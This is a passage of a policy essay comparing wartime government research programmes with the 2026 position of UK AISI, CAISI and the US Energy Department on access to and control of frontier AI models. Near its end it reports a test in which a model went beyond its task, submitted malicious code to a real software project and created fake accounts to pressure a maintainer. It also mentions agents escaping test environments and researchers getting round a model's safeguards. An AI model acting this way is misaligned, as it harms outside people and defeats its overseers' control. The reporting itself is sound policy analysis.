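A patent clause determines who may use an invention, but studying a device also requires having it. The wartime government had the devices because it bought the radars and owned the reactors. A similar clause in an agreement with an AI developer would help much less, because a licence to use a training method would not let a government laboratory examine the inside of the model the company had trained with that method.

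### Where the government had less control

OSRD's medical programmes had weaker versions of these advantages, so they may be a better guide to the position of UK AISI or CAISI than the Rad Lab is. The companies that produced natural penicillin paid for much of the work themselves. OSRD's medical committee had to persuade them to take part, and it helped by passing information between them and arranging waivers from competition law. The companies agreed to let the committee organise the clinical trials and at first supplied the drug free. Monthly production rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

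Many of the companies in the malaria programme signed no formal contract, perhaps because the medical committee used the short-form patent clause. The committee let them submit compounds in confidence to protect their commercial interests. Bush wanted more disclosure than the programme's leader, William Mansfield Clark, was willing to press for. Even so, the committee supported research or tests on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. This work showed that atabrine, an existing drug, was safe and effective for soldiers, and it produced chloroquine, which became an important treatment after the war.

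This is decent evidence that a government can learn a lot from companies that cooperate voluntarily, but there are two reasons to be cautious about applying it to AI. The testers had the drug itself and could give it to as many animals and patients as they needed, whereas an AI safety body can often only put questions to a model and read its answers. The penicillin producers and the government also wanted much the same thing, more penicillin, but a test that finds a dangerous ability in a new model may give the developer a reason to delay a product it wants to sell.

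Plutonium and the radars had no civilian buyers during the war. But the companies expected to use the underlying techniques in their ordinary business afterwards, so they fought over the patent clauses.

The table sets these conditions beside the position of the AI companies.

| Condition | During the war | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government was the only customer | True of plutonium and, allies aside, of military radar | Does not hold. Companies sell to businesses and the public in many countries |
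| The government paid for development | True of radar and the bomb, less so of penicillin | Does not hold. Companies spend their own and their investors' money, on a scale far beyond any government AI safety body's budget |
| The government had rights to the results | True under both patent clauses, though the long form gave only a defence licence | Does not hold. Testing agreements are voluntary and developers keep the weights |
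| The government could bring in another manufacturer | Usually true, though only Alcoa could make the reactor tubes | Holds in part. Several companies train frontier models, but a rival cannot copy a model without its weights |
| The government had legal powers over contractors | True under wartime law | Holds weakly. Britain has no statutory right of access, and although the US government used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, that did not give it design authority over them |
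| Contractors had no civilian market for the product | True of the products during the war, but not of the techniques behind them | Does not hold. The models are what the companies sell |

Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue in *Technology policy and global warming* that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are misleading models for climate policy. Gross and Sampat largely agree, pointing out that both programmes had one technological goal and one government customer, while private companies and households all over the world will have to adopt new energy technology. They think OSRD as a whole, with its many projects and military users, is a somewhat better comparison, although the role of private companies in it also differs from their role in climate policy. The same difficulty applies to AI, and the leading developers have also built their most capable models before any government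 laboratory starts work on them.

Timing affects how the two sides bargain. The companies that refused the first patent clause did so before they had done the work, when the government could change its terms or look for someone else. They won real concessions, but once they had signed, the government had a right to what it was paying for. A government AI safety body usually negotiates after the company has trained the model, when the company has everything it needs and can refuse without losing a contract.

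### The historical premise, restated

The SCR-720 and the Hanford reactors are harder than the magnetron to fit with the argument's historical premise, since a company did much of the design in both cases and the laboratory was wrong about the reactor. The premise should therefore be about control of the work, and about the whole government programme instead of the laboratory alone:

1. The older laboratories belonged to government programmes that controlled the work. The government could set the specification, hold and open the device, order changes and, in most cases, move production elsewhere, even when outsiders had invented or engineered important parts.

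This version is easier to defend, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A state-backed centre would not have to invent its own kind of AI or employ the best model builders to resemble the wartime laboratories. Groves relied on DuPont for the engineering. A centre could in principle have a company train a model under contract, if the government received the weights and the training records and could ask for changes. But a developer with plenty of other customers and investors has much less reason to accept those terms than General Electric had in 1942.

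## What governments have and lack: models, computing capacity and training runs

Neither the British nor the US government had its own frontier model in late 2026. Officials in both countries use such models, and UK AISI and CAISI test them, but private companies trained them and hold the weights of the best ones. So the argument's second premise, that government AI safety bodies lack design authority over frontier models, is true for now.

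A government could end its safety body's reliance on borrowed models by training a frontier model itself. That would take many chips, a lot of money, and people with the right data and know-how. Britain does not have the chips. The US Energy Department has nearly enough, and its main obstacles are money, data and know-how.

### How long Britain's fastest machine would take

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The time it needs is

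time = training operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of peak speed reached)

The last term matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Large training runs have tended to reach about 33 to 40 per cent of peak speed, so the 40 per cent assumed in all the calculations below is fairly generous.

Companies rarely publish how many operations they use to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the number from what developers disclose, or from the model's benchmark scores when they disclose too little. In mid-2026 the largest known run on its list was still Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The true record is probably higher, since the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the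 forum LessWrong, puts a newer model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, at 1.3 × 10²⁷. That estimate is much less careful than Epoch AI's, but it is useful as a second case.

Britain has Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and delivers over 21 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations a second), according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. That speed applies only to 8-bit arithmetic, according to the university's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. Using only eight binary digits for each number makes calculations faster but less precise. In the 64-bit arithmetic that traditional scientific simulations use, the machine runs at about a hundredth of that speed.

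Each chip therefore does about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 5,448 × 3.9 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 gives about 59 million seconds, or a little under two years. The Mythos-sized run would take nearly five years.

Even this estimate is too optimistic, because Nvidia's quoted 8-bit speed assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, which is seldom true in training. Much training also still uses 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed again. At a quarter of the quoted speed, the smaller run would take about seven and a half years and the larger one nearly twenty, and Bristol would have to turn away all other users for that whole time.

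Nobody would start such a run, because it would be far behind the frontier by the time it finished. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 25 times larger after two years. Developers' longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. But Epoch AI also calculates a limit on how long a run should last, since a company that waits too long for one run misses better chips and methods.

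Governments could buy more chips, but companies are buying them in quantities far larger than Isambard-AI contains. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI processors equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Each of Isambard-AI's chips contains one H100, so those shipments were equivalent to roughly one Isambard-AI every six hours.

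### The Energy Department's machines

A US Energy Department presentation from May 2026, hosted by the Idaho National Laboratory, puts the combined speed of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPS (4,000 exaFLOPS), on about 230 megawatts of power. At 40 per cent of that speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take three and a half days.

That is too optimistic. A footnote labels the figure "low precision" without giving the number of bits, and the presentation does not list the machines. The best evidence is a machine called Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois with 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*, vice president Ian Buck puts Solstice at 5,000 exaflops. That is 50 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which is Nvidia's rating for running a finished model with 4-bit arithmetic. Training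 mostly needs more bits. At 16 bits, a total of this kind would be about an eighth as large, and the run would take about a month.

Solstice was not running either. In May Nvidia and the department were still installing Equinox, a smaller Argonne machine with 10,000 chips, and *Genesis Mission*, from Argonne's computing centre (ALCF), describes both as "still in early stages of development". The department originally planned to use an older Nvidia chip, the Blackwell, in both machines, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. The 4 zettaFLOPS almost certainly include Solstice, in either its original or revised version, because the machines the department already had provide far less computing capacity.

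Four large machines were running in November 2026:

- Aurora at Argonne has 63,744 graphics processors, according to ALCF's *Argonne and partners celebrate Aurora supercomputer’s impact on science*.
- Frontier is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.
- El Capitan is at Livermore.
- Lux, also at Oak Ridge, went live that month, as Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported. It has about 10,000 AMD chips and entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers at number 14, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*.

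Based on the chipmakers' published speeds, these four machines together reach roughly 140 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits. Aurora supplies over 50 exaFLOP/s of the total. The table gives the time each set of machines would need, assuming it runs at 40 per cent of peak.

| Machines | Peak speed assumed | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, quoted 8-bit speed | 21 exaFLOP/s | 1.9 years | 4.9 years |
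| Isambard-AI, 16-bit | about 5 exaFLOP/s | 7.5 years | nearly 20 years |
| Energy Department's stated total, "low precision" | 4,000 exaFLOP/s | 3.6 days | 9 days |
| The four running machines, 16-bit | about 140 exaFLOP/s | 3.4 months | 9 months |
| Aurora alone, 16-bit | about 53 exaFLOP/s | 9 months | 23 months |

The four-machine row is an upper limit that nobody could reach in practice, because the machines are in three states and use chips from two makers, and El Capitan exists mainly for nuclear weapons work. The Aurora row is more realistic. If the department gave Aurora to a single job for nine months, it could probably train a model with as many operations as xAI used for Grok 4.

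Later machines will make this easier. Los Alamos is due to have two, Mission and Vision, in 2027, according to the American Institute of Physics. Discovery follows at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2028, according to the laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*. Outside the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation paid for Horizon, the most powerful American academic supercomputer, at the University of Texas. It opened to early users in November (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*).

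The government has less control over these machines than it had over Whirlwind or the SAGE computers, which Forrester's laboratory designed. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said in May that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines," according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Oak Ridge leases Lux and provides the building, power and cooling. Los Alamos has more control over Mission and Vision, which its staff are designing jointly with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia, according to the NNSA (2026).

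### What the money would buy

In the Budget of late 2026, the British government allocated a further £500 million for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and the security of public services such as schools and hospitals. This is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not say how much of the new money is for testing models, and a good deal of it will probably go to councils and hospitals.

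That same November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune reported. At $1.30 to the pound, £500 million is about $650 million, so the company's commitments are nearly 1,400 times larger. This comparison is a bit unfair to the government, because Anthropic will spread the money over years and use much of it to serve paying customers. Past spending gives a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the whole British sum would cover about six days of that spending.

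Still, Britain's $650 million would roughly cover one final training run on last year's scale, if none of it went to testing or hospitals' cyber defences. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 350 million hours on a chip like Isambard-AI's. If a government could rent such chips for $2 an hour, which is only an assumption because prices move a lot, the run would cost about $700 million. Chips would be available for the right price, since the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

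The final training run is usually the smaller part of a model's cost. Before it, researchers test many recipes on smaller models, varying the data, its order, the network design and the settings. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch AI also estimates that final runs took a minority of the research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A state laboratory would have to pay for its own experiments or get the recipes from someone who already had them.

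### Staff, data and know-how

Computing capacity may not be enough without good training methods, as Grok 4 illustrates. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that the other companies had. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained on a podcast why companies run so many experiments first: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

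If xAI, with one of the largest computing clusters in the world, could fall short in this way, an Energy Department laboratory training its first large model probably would too. The department's national laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists and engineers, but very few have trained a frontier model. UK AISI, which has recruited many people from AI companies, may well have more of this experience per head. But it hired them to test models, and a hundred people would be a small team for building one.

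Data is the one thing governments have that the companies want. The Energy Department runs particle accelerators and other large instruments that produce scientific measurements nobody else has. Its Brookhaven laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, on which Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a program for predicting protein shapes. Britain has the National Health Service's records, and Imperial College London leads Nightingale AI, a project on Isambard-AI that combines health data on an unusual scale. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* quotes a British researcher as saying that colleagues abroad envy the data.

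This would help a government build a specialised scientific or medical model. It would help much less with a general model, which also needs enormous quantities of ordinary text and computer code, and the large stocks of graded tasks that companies use in the later stages of training. A government could collect those too, but it would start years behind.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, draws a similar conclusion for the Genesis Mission. It says private companies lead in AI for science and often have more "compute, talent, and dollars" than federal research. It advises the department to think carefully before building any new model. In its view, the best reasons to build one are to release open weights, to train government scientists in building models, and to use the laboratories' special knowledge.

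### What the Genesis Mission's agreements cover

On 18 December 2025, less than a month after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists five developers of leading AI models (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), along with chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, cloud companies, the consultancy Accenture and the prize foundation XPRIZE. The organisations had either answered the department's request for information or already had projects with its laboratories.

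A memorandum of understanding normally records an intention to cooperate and commits neither side to much. The announcement promises research partnerships whose results should work on any maker's hardware. It does not mention the department receiving a developer's weights, seeing how a company trains its models or asking for changes to them. A wartime contractor that signed OSRD's short-form patent clause gave up more than this.

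The Department of Energy's partner list has since grown to more than sixty names, though it no longer includes Anthropic. The department set up a consortium in May 2026, and by July its members included 157 companies and 142 universities, according to Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). That month the department also named its first 278 projects. Microsoft offered $60 million, including $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits for researchers. By December, 70 partners had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).

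These contributions let government scientists use the companies' models without giving the government any authority over them. During the war, by contrast, the state paid companies to build things that the state then owned.

The amount of new public money is disputed. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments, which would be about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in that quarter alone. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood argues that the Department of Energy mostly relabelled research funds it already had, and that $320 million announced in December 2025 included programmes older than the Genesis Mission. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research money (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The administration asked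 Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, which would help pay for new supercomputers, but the House signalled that it would leave the money out.

The government's control over model design depends less on the size of the budget than on how Gil wants to spend it. He said in December that the laboratories would adapt existing models with their own data and specialist knowledge, and would not build leading models independently. He expects staff to use open models, to keep costs down, for about 75 per cent of the text and data they process with AI. The government's lack of its own frontier model is therefore partly a choice at present, though the department could change this plan.

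One of the mission's agreements will at least give the laboratories models they can alter. The American start-up Reflection AI will supply models that the department can customise for its data, and will use the department's computers for the work, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model when it signed.

### Does Genesis-Science-1 count as design authority?

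Genesis-Science-1 is the mission's most interesting test of the second premise. It is an open-weight model for scientific research that the Department of Energy is developing with Arcee AI, a small American company. Arcee announced the model on 22 July 2026. On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) launched a wider programme of open models for science, of which Genesis-Science-1 is the first.

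Arcee leads the development of Genesis-Science-1, curates the data, and trains and releases the model, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). Scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed material, choose typical research tasks, design evaluations and check the results. The tasks include modernising old scientific code and keeping long simulations going when something fails. Arcee also found the computing capacity, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), although its partner runs some of the fastest computers in the world.

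The department's reasons for wanting the weights would have made sense to the Rad Lab's physicists. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, keep one version for years, adapt it to a narrow field, and avoid depending permanently on a company's servers for access. Arcee cannot take the model back once the department has the weights.

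Measured against the definition of design authority, the result is mixed:

- The department can specify part of the model, since its scientists choose the tasks and write the evaluations, but Arcee is in charge of the design and the training.
- It will hold the finished model and can take it apart. Contributors whom the programme selects also get early access for evaluation while Arcee is still developing it.
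- It can change its own copy as much as it likes. Changing how Arcee trains the next version would need Arcee's agreement.
- It chose the company, and could choose another for a later model. The planned release consists of the weights, a technical report and some demonstration material, so a new company would not necessarily get everything it needed to repeat the training.

The department's role is closer to the army's in the development of the SCR-584 radar than to the Rad Lab's, because the company builds the prototype. The department still gets much more from the company than UK AISI gets from the developers it tests. If a stronger contract covered partly trained versions and the training records, the department's position would be close to the one Groves had with DuPont.

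Genesis-Science-1 does not refute the second premise, which concerns frontier models. It is a specialised model for scientific work, and nothing in the plans suggests that it will compete with the best general models. Arcee's record supports the same conclusion. According to a Fortune headline on its website, Arcee AI's *Building Open Intelligence*, the company trained four models for $20 million, which is about 3 per cent of a rough estimate of the rental cost for a single run the size of Grok 4.

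## Access by permission: how governments get models and how they have lost them

The Energy Department will keep the weights of Genesis-Science-1, but no developer of a closed frontier model has announced that it will let a government AI safety body do the same. UK AISI and CAISI test the models that companies agree to lend them, and any company can refuse either body. UK AISI faces a further difficulty because most of the companies it works with are American. In September 2026, according to press reports, those companies withheld their new models from British testers because the White House asked them to.

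### From promises to agreements

In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. A month later seven American companies promised the Biden White House that independent experts would test their systems before release. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, companies and governments agreed to work together on testing models both before and after release. These promises were voluntary, and they did not specify which models a company would lend, how many weeks before launch it would lend them, or whether testers would get the version the public would use.

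These gaps caused trouble almost at once. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted UK AISI to explain what tests it was running, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice.

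Clark had a point, because a developer may keep changing a model until shortly before launch. If testers get it early, they may spend their time on a version that nobody will use, and if they get it late, the company has little time to act on what they find. Delaying a launch also costs a lot of money when a competitor is about to release something similar.

Access improved in the summer of 2024. Anthropic gave UK AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June. On 29 August, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work closely with UK AISI when giving the companies feedback. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

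Under Trump, CAISI renegotiated both agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering an order on clearing new models before release. The timing may have helped, since companies that expect compulsory testing have a reason to agree to voluntary testing.

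The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, continue testing them afterwards, and do other research with the companies. By May it had completed more than forty evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often lend CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. If a model only refuses, testers cannot tell whether it has dangerous knowledge. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where staff from other agencies can ask questions that are secret.

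NIST did not mention any right to the weights or training records, or any duty on companies to fix what the testers find, and it described the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary. CAISI therefore has rather good access for an organisation with a few dozen staff, but only for as long as five companies want to provide it.

### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

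UK AISI tested the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before their launch in June, according to Anthropic's own account as reported by Quartz (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro calls this the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, but that is probably true only if one counts from the summer of 2024.

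Nobody explained the refusal at first, and Anthropic did not answer ITPro's questions before publication. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to the Financial Times. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models. The Cabinet Office was much calmer in public. Its spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had, only the week before, tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, ahead of its release.

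Politico offered an explanation on 24 September, which Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, summarises. Citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with the launch two days earlier of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

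A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The administration said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before American companies shared the models with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may find them in government networks, so there is a case for letting the owners of those networks use it first. The official also gave Politico a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

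This last claim is hard to reconcile with the record if it means that British testers always had to wait for an American review to finish. UK AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, and it tested GPT-6 Astra in about the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The official may have meant only that American agencies go first, and they could have finished with Astra in time for the British to test it. Otherwise, the policy was newer than the official suggested, or officials had not applied it consistently.

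Anthropic's explanation has to come from its launch announcement, which Stan quotes. The company wrote that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This fits Politico's account. It also leaves open how hard the White House had to push. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and earlier in the year it had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. As RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* puts it in an analysis of the June events, a company in that position has little leverage to refuse. (RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

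UK AISI staff could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but they lost access to a version of the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and they lost the weeks of testing before launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains why those weeks are valuable. By September 2025, Anthropic was giving government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, configurations it did not offer to the public, and data from its safeguards. It changed its defences in response to what they found. A test after launch can still uncover a flaw, but attackers may have found it by then too.

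The size of this loss is debatable. RUSI warns against treating pre-release access as better in itself, because many pre-launch tests use harmless stand-ins for real attacks and the results depend heavily on the software around the model. On this view, a good team with plenty of time to study the released model might learn more than it would in two hurried weeks before launch. But later access does not solve the problem if the company, or its government, also decides how long the team gets.

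On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed itself and would again let American developers give UK AISI early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so this account rests on one newspaper and its sources.

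*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the length of the interruption as 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days, and it may have begun earlier, since UK AISI would normally have received the model before the launch. The reversal concerned what the companies may share, and the reports of it do not mention UK AISI receiving Mythos 5.1 itself.

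As far as anyone has reported, neither British law nor the institute's agreements changed in those weeks. Access stopped at the request of an office in Washington and resumed after a minister spoke to the people who could restore it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

### What the June withdrawal gave the US government

The American government does not train frontier models either, but in June 2026 it took two of them off the market. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set out a voluntary process in which developers would share new models with the government up to 30 days before wider release. According to RUSI, the government would see the models before any other partner, and a classified threshold would determine which models the process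 covered. The order also contained a promise that the process would not become a licensing regime.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Three days after that, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an export control directive. Export controls normally restrict goods or technology leaving a country, but they can also cover sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

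The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. Anthropic reran the work on weaker models, and eight of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough that anyone with access to the eight models and the Amazon report could check it.

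Anthropic worked with officials on a remedy. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. By the company's count, the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than the old one did. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back the next day.

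OpenAI had a similar experience without receiving a directive. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the company agreed to a limited rollout, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in writing that this was "not our preferred long term model". According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives told reporters that the voluntary process in Trump's order did not yet exist. In July, CNBC's sources said that the administration was now dictating which companies could have early access to the most capable models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House maintained that taking part was voluntary. By October, Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, was calling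 the result a licensing system in practice.

A government can have a great deal of power to stop a company from offering a model, or to decide who may use it, and much less ability to study it. To study a model, a laboratory needs it for long enough, and in a complete enough form, to find out how it behaves and why. Before September, Britain had a fair amount of access for study but almost no power over release. It could report a dangerous flaw to Anthropic, but it could not have done what Lutnick did with one letter.

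The letter gave the US government no information about Fable 5. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that officials received the weights or the training records. They acted on another company's research, and if Anthropic is right about the eight weaker models, they probably misjudged it. Someone with both powers could have run the comparison before deciding whether to suspend a product with customers worldwide.

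A wartime parallel is the Commissioner of Patents' power to keep inventions secret, which did not give any laboratory a working device. The Signal Corps had more than this with the SCR-584, because it had the radar itself and could ask General Electric to change the circuit. In June, officials could object to Fable 5's safeguards and worked with Anthropic on the repair, but Anthropic trained the new classifier.

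Stopping a release also leaves the developer free to keep training the model and using it internally. Lutnick's directive went a little further because it covered foreign employees, but as worded it still allowed American staff to keep working with both models. This kind of power is rather limited for anyone who worries mainly about what companies do with their most capable systems before launch.

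In practice, though, one power can help a government get the other. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised that its technical staff would work beside government evaluators, and that it would share what it learned about serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). Some of this continued existing work, and the company says it had been talking to the government for ten weeks. But the list of promises is longer than anything NIST announced in May, and the eighteen days Anthropic spent without its two best models on general sale very likely influenced it.

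Other countries cannot easily bargain in this way. Read literally, the directive covered all foreigners, including British government testers, and RUSI concludes that allies can lose a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes. Trump has also argued that AI developers should largely police themselves, and Butcher mentions a self-regulation accord that the companies signed in Washington with Trump looking on. The administration's actions towards Anthropic and UK AISI are about who gets a model, so they are compatible with letting companies decide how they make it.

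### Can a borrower judge the lender?

A testing body that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be gentle with it. If a critical report annoys the company, the next model may come late or not at all. Staff could soften a finding, or leave it in a private memo, without being asked. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they see only what the body publishes. The Signal Corps, by contrast, could record every fault in a General Electric radar set and still receive another set the following month, because the army had ordered them.

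UK AISI has nonetheless published an unflattering account of a borrowed model. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real harm had resulted.

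This is only limited evidence that the institute does not shield the companies that lend it models. UK AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as was its normal practice then, so the report was partly an admission of its own mistake. Because outsiders had received malicious code, keeping quiet would also have been hard to defend. ITPro notes that Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, so the institute was not the first to disclose such behaviour.

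The work the institute published on 23 October is better evidence. Its researchers went beyond the incident report and the tighter security that followed, rebuilding the original test in simulation to find out why the model had behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other providers' models. The institute therefore criticised several of its lenders at once, twelve days after the Telegraph reported that it could borrow from them again.

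Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, so it and UK AISI must have coordinated their timing. Each describes the other's work as independent. The company probably knew roughly what was coming, and a tester in UK AISI's position may have little choice but to give it notice. But giving notice does not give the company a veto, and the abstract of the British paper does not read as if a company had edited it.

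Politico's sources said Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request, which also applied to OpenAI. The reporting does not support the idea that Anthropic was punishing the institute for the August report, although the model launched less than a month later. According to TechSpot, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations for a time after the incidents and added more containment before restarting them, but none of the reports gives the pause as the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

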